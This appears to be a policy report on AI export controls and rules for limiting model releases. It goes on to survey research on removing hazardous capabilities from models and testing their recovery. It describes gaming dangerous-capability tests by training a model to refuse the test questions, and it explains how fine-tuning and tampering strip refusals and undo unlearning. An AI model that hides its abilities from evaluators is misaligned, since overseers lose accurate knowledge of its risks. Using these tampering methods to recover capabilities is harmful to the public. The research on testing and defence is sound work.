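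Chinese and American officials have treated hosted models differently. China requires an export licence only if restricted technology leaves the country, a ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Foreigners who use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app do not receive the technology itself, so the requirement does not apply. Installing the model on servers abroad counts as an export. Lutnick's June order rested on the opposite reading, that a foreign customer needed a licence just to use Fable 5.

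The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, and the ministry says that new open-source releases can get an "automatic" licence almost as soon as the company files. The procedure for these licences is undefined, and Colville asks whether it will be extra paperwork or a new way to control China's open-source developers. If officials may refuse an automatic licence, they will be able to veto the release of the country's strongest open-weight models.

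One part of the announcement took effect immediately: since October 16, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the proposed list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls this step unprecedented for a catalogue revision and explains it as a way to collect data before the final decision. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). According to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process within a week and now have "open-source and overseas licensing rights" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

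The public consultation closed on November 15. Akin wrote five days later that the scope of the controlled technologies was still unsettled, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on December 3, still described the changes as a proposal. The new bans and licence requirements do not bind exporters until the ministries issue a final catalogue, though exporters have to register in the meantime.

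### The rules side by side

| Rule | Which models | Who decides | What officials can order | Penalty | How a limit ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10^25 operations, or designated | European Commission | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal, recall | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Binding commitments, a new decision or a court ruling |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26 operations | Attorney general enforces | No limit on release | $1 million per violation | Not applicable |
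| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Over 10^26 operations | State officials enforce | No limit on release | $1 million, then $3 million | Not applicable |
| US order of June 2 (in force) | Those whose developers volunteer | The developer | Nothing | None | Not applicable |
| Senate draft (stalled) | The most advanced | Federal government | Audits, blocking a release | Not settled | Court challenge; the rest not settled |
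| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Federal government, reportedly with a court order | Blocking a release | Not reported | Not reported |
| China's draft catalogue | 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or top ten; separate bans for attack tools | Commerce ministry and its local offices | Refusal of a licence, or an outright ban | Fines, or prosecution in serious cases | A licence, or removal from the catalogue |

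Two of these rules could push a developer to remove a capability. The Commission's power to request measures against a systemic risk is broad enough to cover retraining a model, but the Act has no test of whether the retraining worked. China's proposed ban on attack tools depends partly on performance. Colville mentions high success rates at generating and running malicious code, at escaping from sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers test software) and at self-replication. A company that wants to publish its weights abroad would have good reason to lower its scores below those thresholds, but training the model to refuse the test questions would also lower them, without removing the ability.

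### What compute thresholds miss

Legislators favor counting training operations because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and because nobody has to run tests to draw out what a model can do. The count is a proxy for ability, so it works only if strong models need more computing than weak ones.

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that undermine the most popular threshold, 10^26 training operations. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that better methods had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Outsiders had typically overestimated Anthropic's computing, so a regulator relying on their estimates might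 have wrongly believed that the law covered some of its models.

SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as original training, which might push some of those Anthropic models over its compute threshold. For any that stay below it, Anthropic would not have to publish the report that the law requires with a new frontier model. Colville puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 10^26 operations. Two companies selling rival products of similar ability could then have different legal duties because one trains more efficiently.

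The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers need a third as much computing each year to reach a given ability. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, just above the European threshold. In the third year it would fall below that threshold too. The Commission can change its threshold without new legislation and can designate individual models, so the EU can correct this if its officials notice in time.

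China's draft handles efficient models better than the American laws do, because a model trained with too few operations to reach a threshold might still rank in the top ten. But a ranking only compares a model with its competitors. As the whole field improves, the eleventh-best model of 2028 may be far more dangerous than the best of 2026 and still not need a licence based on its rank. A developer also can't know before training where its model will rank. A test of the dangerous ability itself would avoid both problems, if someone could run it reliably.

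### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a licence requirement for publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", where a speaker needs official permission before publishing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

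The best precedents for developers come from encryption cases. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish source code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was expressive and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Researchers publish weights, as programmers publish code, partly so that others can study and build on them.

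Those judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas about programming. Nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way, and an automatic process sets them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but gave the government more room to regulate what code does when a computer runs it. This reasoning would fit a limit on models that can break into a power grid fairly well, but it would fit a limit on models that explain how to make a pathogen less well, because the government would be objecting to the information itself.

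For a hosted model, a free-speech claim would have to rest on the answers users receive. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whatever the courts eventually decide. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time or go to court, must carry the burden of proof there, and must allow a prompt final ruling by a judge. The June order had none of these protections. The Senate draft would have given companies a court hearing but apparently left them to start the case. Requiring the government to obtain a court order comes closer to the *Freedman* standard. These safeguards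 favour short restrictions with regular review, so a permanent ban on publishing a model would be the hardest limit to defend.

### How easily each rule could be repealed

The AI Diffusion Rule shows that one administration can impose an export control and the next can undo it, both without a vote in Congress. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, required licences to export the weights of closed models whose training took 10^26 operations or more. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

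Executive orders are just as fragile. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above the same threshold, and Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. Trump or any successor could revoke the order of June 2, 2026 with a signature. A letter to a single company, like Lutnick's, is even easier to withdraw.

Repealing a state law requires a vote in the legislature, but federal action could also stop a state from enforcing it. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". Congress can, and the Senate draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain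 AI risks. Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The Senate's approach would leave the country dependent on a single federal rule. If a later Congress repealed that rule, nothing would remain in force unless the states' laws revived.

The AI Act is probably the hardest of these rules to repeal, because the Commission would have to propose the change and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree. Even so, in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which had not yet begun to apply. In China the two ministries revise the catalogue themselves and have promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. They have also used it for bargaining. In 2020 they added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless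 its Chinese owner sold the American business.

Decisions made under a statute can be easier to reverse than the statute is to repeal. The Commission could lift its restriction on a particular model without any change to the AI Act, and China's ministries could license a model without amending the catalogue.

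## Removing a capability during or after training

A removed capability does not return when officials lift an order, but how well the removal lasts depends largely on when the developer acts.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Shorter stages follow, using selected documents, practice tasks and examples of good answers. Capabilities removed during pretraining have generally proved harder to restore than those removed from a finished model. But the developer has to decide what to remove before anyone can test what the model would have been able to do.

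### Leaving the material out

In data filtering, the developer searches the training corpus for documents on a subject, removes them and trains on the rest in the usual way. If the filter worked, the final model and every checkpoint saved during training contain little information about the subject. The developer therefore can't undo the removal by going back to an earlier checkpoint, which would otherwise be the easiest way.

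In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to try to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless facts as a stand-in. They tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms, and more than 90% of the corpus needed no further review. In one version, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then reviewed the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the corpus. Running it took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main corpus.

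The team measured the result with a multiple-choice exam on virology, bioweapons and related techniques. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option exam, so they discarded questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also prepared a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

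The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers of the kind the filter had removed, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. Other researchers challenged this finding in 2026. Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text.

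A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer with a summary of a particular scientific paper and hard without it. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary defeated every combination of defences. The researchers note that someone who can already find the right paper gains less from having a model explain it. A developer hosting a filtered model could even make use of this weakness by connecting the model to a library of sensitive papers only for approved users. Cutting off the library would then be as easy as switching off Fable 5, and would not affect other customers.

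The team also tried to improve on filtering alone by teaching the filtered models false biology. This failed and often raised their exam scores, possibly because the models still learned from the invented documents what such questions and answers tend to look like.

Dropping whole documents is crude, because a page on hospital management may be lost over one paragraph on infections. Token filtering, developed by Rathi and Radford (2026), keeps the page and hides only the relevant words. The version used for comparison in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) replaces each medical token with a blank marker and does not train the model to predict it. The model still learns from the rest of the page. Some medical knowledge can get through either kind of filter, because no classifier recognises every relevant passage and a model can learn about a subject indirectly from related subjects.

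### Training against the subject

Glarou and Jaggi therefore use the discarded documents in training. Their November 2026 method, DETER, filters the corpus and then interrupts pretraining at intervals to make the model worse at the unwanted subject. Ordinary training changes the weights so that the model predicts a text better. During the interruptions, DETER uses gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the opposite direction, so that the model gets worse at predicting the most typical of the removed documents.

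The researchers trained models of four sizes, the largest with 1.03 billion parameters, and used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of the corpus, and took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps. To measure each model's resistance to relearning, they fine-tuned it on papers from PubMed, a medical database, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They ran the same attack on models protected by token filtering, and on filtered models also treated with RMU, a popular unlearning method applied after pretraining.

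| Model size | Fine-tuning to undo filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering plus RMU | DETER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 1.26 times as much | 1.34 times | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.51 times | 1.43 times | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.50 times | 1.40 times | 13.53 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.16 times | 1.47 times | 20.36 times |

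DETER's advantage grew with the size of the model, while RMU's stayed flat. But even at the largest size, training on only 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, undid the suppression.

That figure also looks puzzling beside *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering alone withstood about 300 million tokens. The use of different tests probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, without learning much medicine, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested its models on exam questions. On medical exam questions, DETER's largest model kept its lead over filtering alone until the end of the attack, but token filtering had caught up by then. The multiple of 20 therefore measures how long a model takes to predict medical papers normally again, and it may overstate how long the model takes to regain useful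 medical knowledge, including knowledge that could help a poisoner.

In one technical comparison, an inspector who tested only the finished models would have picked the worse of two methods for removing medical knowledge. Training software maintains running averages of recent adjustments to the weights, and the methods differed in whether ordinary training and suppression shared these averages or each had its own. With shared averages, the finished model seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge, but nearly all of that extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

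### What small models and harmless subjects can show

Studies like these need small models because each comparison requires training from scratch several models that differ in only one respect. Nobody does that with a model that takes months and a data centre to train. Because the subjects are harmless, researchers can publish their data, attacks and, in some cases, models, so others can check the work. The results are good evidence about which methods work better under the same attack.

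The *Deep Ignorance* and DETER experiments are much weaker evidence about how a method would perform on a leading model. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a three-trillion-parameter-class model, which makes it more than 400 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models and roughly 3,000 times as large as DETER's biggest. Larger models may be better at working out a missing fact from the surrounding science, or at learning it from a few examples, and either would make filtering less effective. Alternatively, suppression may keep getting stronger as models grow, as it did in the DETER experiments. Testing four model sizes isn't enough to settle this, particularly since Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler suppression setting for the largest model and trained each model only once.

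Medicine is also a broad field that fills a large part of the internet, while the knowledge that worries governments, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, is narrow and scattered through specialist papers. O'Brien and colleagues studied a subject closer to that knowledge, but they tested their models only on exam questions. The models had no training in following instructions or using tools, and the researchers stopped improving them once the unfiltered version got about half of the original exam right. An exam score is weak evidence of whether a model could guide somebody through months of laboratory work.

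### Unlearning in a finished model

Filtering cannot help once a model is finished, as Fable 5 was in June, because the developer would have to train a replacement from scratch. A government that wants to remove a capability from an existing model has to rely on unlearning, which is cheaper and quicker than retraining but often fails to withstand fine-tuning.

Most unlearning methods take a finished model and train it further using two collections of text. The forget set covers the unwanted subject, and the retain set represents everything the model should still be able to do. The training is meant to make the model worse on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set the same.

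RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the model's internal calculations. As a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that encodes what it has worked out so far. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless hidden states when it reads about the forbidden subject. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write the forgetting part as the first term of this formula, and the second term stands for the retaining part:

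L = E[ Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ] + λR

Training adjusts the weights to make L, the total loss, as small as possible. The symbols have these meanings:

- E takes the average over the documents in the forget set, and Σₜ adds up the results for every token t in a document.
- h(t) is the model's hidden state at token t.
- u is a random list of numbers of the same length as h(t), and c is a number, chosen by the developer, that scales it up or down.
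- ‖h(t) − c·u‖² is the squared distance between the hidden state and the random target, so it shrinks as the hidden state turns into noise.
- R measures how far the hidden states on the retain set have drifted from their original values, and λ sets how heavily that drift counts.

After RMU, a model handles text about the targeted subject poorly, at least at first. When Xiao and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, its score on a test of cyberattack knowledge fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

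The team then checked whether unlearning had removed the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on 80% of the forget set and testing it on the other 20%. They divided the set so that the two parts had few facts in common, so any improvement on the held-back part should come mainly from knowledge that the unlearning had hidden. The score returned to 54.6%, nearly the original level. In a parallel experiment on biology, the score rose from 26.7% to 49.8%, compared with 64.0% before unlearning.

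Xiao and colleagues attribute the weakness to the model's hidden states, which vary mostly along a few main directions that many texts share. Unlearning changes the model mainly along those directions, and fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. Their method ignores the main directions when it calculates the loss, which forces the changes into less prominent ones. This alone barely helped RMU, and the cyber score still recovered to 53.9%. Combined with two other recent techniques, it limited the recovered score to 31.6%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. The attack used only text from the same forget set, so a better-equipped attacker might recover more.

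Another approach is to repeat the unlearning when it wears off. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate a change to the weights that removes a capability while disturbing the model's other answers as little as possible. Fine-tuning weakens the effect, but the developer can often add the same change again with little computation. A company that sells fine-tuning of a hosted model could do this after every customer's job. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the person who fine-tunes it has no reason to reapply the change.

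### Blocking what a model might learn later

A model may also lack a dangerous ability at release and gain it when a buyer fine-tunes the model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes making the model hard to train on the forbidden subject.

Fine-tuning calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weights accordingly. The results of this calculation, called gradients, pass through millions of gates inside the model. If a gate's input is far below zero, the gate hardly responds to small changes, so almost no gradient gets through and the weights feeding that gate barely change.

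The researchers first train a disposable copy of the model briefly on the forbidden subject to see which gates open wider as it learns. They then discard the copy and train the original to push the inputs of those gates far below zero on forbidden text, while also suppressing answers on the subject and preserving the model's normal behaviour. The model a buyer receives should work normally and learn other subjects normally, but struggle with the forbidden one.

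The experiments used facts about fictional authors to ensure that the models had never seen them. The attacker then fine-tuned each model on different facts about the same people. The team recorded how well the models could reproduce these facts, counting only attacks that left a model at least 90% as useful as before. On the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, the defence cut the attacker's best score from 50% to 28%, and on the three-billion version from 51% to 4%. On the eight-billion version, the score rose from 54% without the defence to 86% with it. On the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the attacker scored above 98% with or without the defence.

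Gradient sealing protected Qwen3.5-9B for a while when the defender had trained on exactly the facts that the attacker later used, but no developer can count on predicting those facts. In a separate test on a model that already had hazardous knowledge, gradient sealing held the biology score after an attack to 34.1%, compared with 65.4% for the unprotected model. The score with RMU was 34.8%, so either gradient sealing adds little there or the attack, at 150 training steps, was too short to tell the two methods apart.

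### Refusal training removes nothing

Refusal training also starts from a finished model. The model is trained on dangerous requests and examples of polite refusals until a refusal becomes the most likely answer. The trained model still has the dangerous capability, as OpenAI confirmed when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's researchers disabled the refusals without harming the models' capabilities. They also trained the models on specialist material and taught them to use tools such as a web browser.

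Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which a little more fine-tuning removes. The RMU results suggest that some unlearning methods work similarly, although their inventors intended them to do more than add a wrapper. A regulator therefore cannot rely on a method's name or purpose to decide whether it counts as removal.

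### Two commercial models

Moonshot and Tencent both filtered training data to weaken the hacking abilities of their autumn 2026 models. Moonshot gave more detail. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found hacking material in two of the later stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One was mid-training, in which a model reads selected documents after the main corpus. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Moonshot removed the hacking material from both stages and kept general programming.

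Moonshot also trained a similar model without these measures for comparison. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the filtered model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the unfiltered one scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model can meet that standard and still be very good at hacking.

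The comparison is also the best part of Moonshot's account, because a score for the filtered model alone would not have shown the filter's effect. But it means Moonshot has had a more capable version on its own computers. A regulator that asks for this kind of evidence will often be asking the developer to create the model that the rule is meant to prevent, and would need to ensure that the developer deletes it afterwards.

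CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. These government results cannot substitute for a test of K3.1 Pro, because the newer model did better than K3 on Moonshot's own test even after filtering.

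Tencent restricted the security material in Hy4's training to defensive uses, such as identifying software flaws and helping to fix them. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista for Reuters, reports that the filter removed material on developing exploits, penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The article also says the company's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software. Tencent also judged that the model could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. It released Hy4 on November 4 and promised to publish the weights and a report on its safety testing later.

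Tencent did not announce a comparison like Moonshot's, so a finding of no higher risk does not show how much the filter contributed. Tencent had also already published the weights of a 770-billion-parameter preview of Hy4 in August. If it trained that preview on unfiltered data, anyone who wants the missing skills can start from the earlier model.

Hy4 is also designed to keep the ability to find vulnerabilities, which was most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. An American official applying the Commerce Department's reasoning could have objected to this skill, which Tencent classed as defensive.

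Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". Moonshot's figures support both points.

### The price in useful abilities

Every removal method risks damaging something the developer wants to keep. When Xiao and colleagues used standard RMU to remove cyber knowledge, Llama's score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 65.1% to 52.8%. Removing the biology material brought it down to 45.5%. No company would willingly sell a model that had lost so much general knowledge, so requiring this kind of unlearning would come close to a ban.

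Newer methods do less damage to the capabilities a model is meant to keep. In the largest DETER model, general text prediction barely worsened. Performance in biology, which overlaps with medicine, fell more than in other subjects, but less than under token filtering or RMU. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting to suppress medical knowledge after 60% of pretraining made it harder to restore than starting at the beginning, but also did more harm to biology.

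A keyword filter that discards 8% of a corpus will remove many harmless documents, and standard exams may not reveal what the model failed to learn as a result. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce these errors. Even then, a government would have to decide for itself where the boundary of a dangerous subject should lie. The team avoided that decision by accepting an existing exam as the definition.

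### Why hacking is harder to separate than biology

*Deep Ignorance* tentatively suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of training documents, such as how to alter a particular virus, but not for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. A model can be rude without knowing rare facts, and it may need examples of rudeness in its training data to recognise and avoid it.

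Hacking lies somewhere between the two. Some of it depends on specialised facts, such as the details of a known flaw, but much of it is reading code closely and noticing where it could go wrong, which a model learns from ordinary programming. The developers of Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills, which are a large part of what customers want. Those skills probably account for much of the 81% it still scored.

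*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes how removing a harmful capability from a model can also damage a useful one. An engineer checking whether a software patch works and an attacker looking for a way around it use the same vocabulary and system commands. The model represents the two tasks similarly in its early and middle layers and distinguishes them mainly in the later ones. Training that disrupts the attack therefore tends to disrupt the patch check as well.

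Ronchetti's solution is to record the internal directions that a model uses for harmless security questions and block any change along them. One version, which edits the weights in a single calculation, kept at least 99.6% accuracy on harmless questions matched to the dangerous ones. But the score on a test of hazardous cyber knowledge fell only from 41.1% to 39.1% on Google's Gemma model, and from 38.4% to 31.5% on IBM's Granite. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the edit removed about an eighth of this knowledge from Gemma and half from Granite. Preserving more of a model's defensive skills seems to leave more of its offensive skills intact.

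Xiao and colleagues' results appear to show the opposite, since RMU damaged general knowledge more when it removed biology than when it removed cyber material. But their cyber test consists of multiple-choice questions about hacking. After RMU, a model could fail these questions and still be able to break into a computer, which is what worries governments.

For cybersecurity, a removal order would probably either leave much of a model's attacking ability in place or remove abilities that are useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A security team often needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. A developer that hosts its models can limit exploit writing to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but a company that publishes weights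 has to release the same abilities to everyone.

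## Testing whether a removed capability can be recovered

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone try to restore what the developer removed, so a regulator needs to know how much work that would take. The model's score at release is a poor guide to this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of free-response questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that after OpenAI's staff trained the model to comply and to do better at biology, it outscored human experts, who get about 20%.

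Unlearning can produce equally misleading scores. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object in *Position* that most tests of unlearning treat a failure to give the expected answer as proof of forgetting, so a model that always replies "I don't know" can get full marks. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material by rephrasing the question, asking it in another language, or rounding the weights to fewer digits, which people routinely do to save memory. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed research up to mid-2026 and found no method that left a model equivalent to one trained without the material. They consider that equivalence the minimum useful standard for hazardous knowledge.

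The UK AI Security Institute points out that auditors who can only send questions to an open-weight model cannot assess what it might do after somebody modifies it. To find out, they have to modify it themselves and record the resources this takes.

### Defining what must not come back

A recovery test needs a description of the forbidden capability and a score at which the tester will consider it restored. Yoon and colleagues note that a requirement to make a model forget bomb-making might cover only step-by-step instructions, or much of the chemistry behind them. How broadly to define the capability is a policy decision, and if the regulator doesn't make it, the tester will have to.

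Turning the description into a score is also difficult. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. Nobody can safely measure that directly, so OpenAI uses substitute tasks, such as finding the mistake in a harmless laboratory procedure. On one of these tests, it compares models with an expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 54%.

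When OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss, it also considered how much the model added to the dangers of open-weight models already available. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add only a little and still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. An order to remove a capability therefore needs to set a fixed score that the model must stay below, whatever other models can do.

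### Reference models

The tester also needs another model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues take theirs from the original definition of machine unlearning. Let D be the training data, F the part whose influence the developer must remove, and D∖F everything else. Unlearning is exact if

P(Θ′) = P(Θ_R)

where Θ′ is the model after unlearning and Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on D∖F. P stands for the probability distribution over the models that each procedure could produce, since training involves chance. Exact equality is rarely attainable for a large model, so testers ask whether the two models behave alike to within a chosen tolerance.

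The retrained model shows how a model behaves when it has never seen the material. It will still get some questions right by guessing or by reasoning from related science. If the treated model scores far below the retrained model, the treatment is probably suppressing answers. A tester can also fine-tune both models on the removed material. If the treated model learns the material much faster, it probably still contained the knowledge.

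The upper reference point is a model trained on all the data, because an attacker who matches its performance has recovered the whole capability. Glarou and Jaggi used such a model for DETER. For each protected model, they searched for the fine-tuning settings that let it match the reference with the fewest tokens, then averaged the results of three runs.

Either reference model can cost as much to train as the model under test. A developer that used unlearning already has the original model but would still have to train one without the material. A developer that filtered its training data would instead have to train an unfiltered model, as Glarou and Jaggi did.

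OpenAI tested the effect of reducing biology data by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. It had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining but not in o4-mini's. After similar training to stop both models from refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data apparently had little effect. However, the two models also differed in other ways, and the result provides little evidence about filters that remove nearly everything on a subject.

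A model retrained without the removed data is useful for diagnosis but is a poor standard for deciding whether a model passes. Under the definition of unlearning, a model may keep any ability it would have had without that data. A government worried about cyberattacks has no reason to accept this, because a model that learned how to attack a power grid from ordinary programming manuals is just as dangerous as one trained on descriptions of such attacks.

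### Setting the tester's budget

Anyone with enough data and computing can teach a model almost anything, so a test result means little unless the tester also reports the resources used. Wallace and colleagues described a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker lacks the money or skill to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

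Defences against harmful fine-tuning often look strong because the test stopped early. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on four open-weight models, continuing the same attack for three passes through the training data. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than at release. On one Llama model, at the fastest training setting, the defended versions were almost as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability.

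The tester's motives also affect the result. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, whereas other teams have broken the best defences with only several hundred training steps. Inventors probably search less hard for attacks that would defeat their own defence. A regulator should therefore ask for the score at several fine-tuning budgets, up to the point where the capability returns, and should distrust a single pass at a budget that the developer chose.

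### Searching for the cheapest attack

Fine-tuning is the most studied kind of tampering, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists several others that a worst-case test should cover. People can delete some of the weights, round them, edit them directly, merge them with another model's weights, or steer the model's internal calculations while it runs. Casper and colleagues add that a defence can withstand some kinds of tampering and fail against others. Trying every combination of method and settings would take too much computation, and nobody yet knows which ones a tester can safely skip.

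*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study so far. It subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of different settings for each pairing of model and attack. Most of the models had no more than eight billion parameters, though some had 32 or 70 billion. A separate program graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

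An attack counted only if the model's score on a general exam fell by no more than a tenth. Without this condition, the worst-looking results can come from models that agree to every request but can no longer help. The exam is a reasonable stand-in for broader ability. When the exam score fell by a tenth or more, scores for mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions did too in 79% to 89% of cases.

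Even with the condition, every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama with published defences against tampering. The team also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training seemed to make models more resistant in one family and less resistant in another, so results for one company's model don't reliably predict results for another's.

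TamperBench measured how well refusals survive, so its scores do not show whether a removed capability would return. But the software can also test models that lack the knowledge, and a recovery test could use the same search. In symbols, the recovery cost for a pass mark s is

C(s) = min cost(a), over all attempts a in A with K(a) ≥ s and U(a) ≥ 0.9 U₀

- A is the set of tampering attempts that the tester made, and cost(a) is what attempt a used in data, computing, time and skill.
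- K(a) is the model's score on the forbidden capability after the attempt.
- U(a) is its score for general ability after the attempt, and U₀ is the score before.

The formula takes the minimum because an attacker will copy the working method that needs the fewest resources. A contains only the methods the tester thought of, so the true minimum may be lower than C(s). It cannot be higher, provided that the tester has counted everything each attempt used.

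### What OpenAI's attempt achieved

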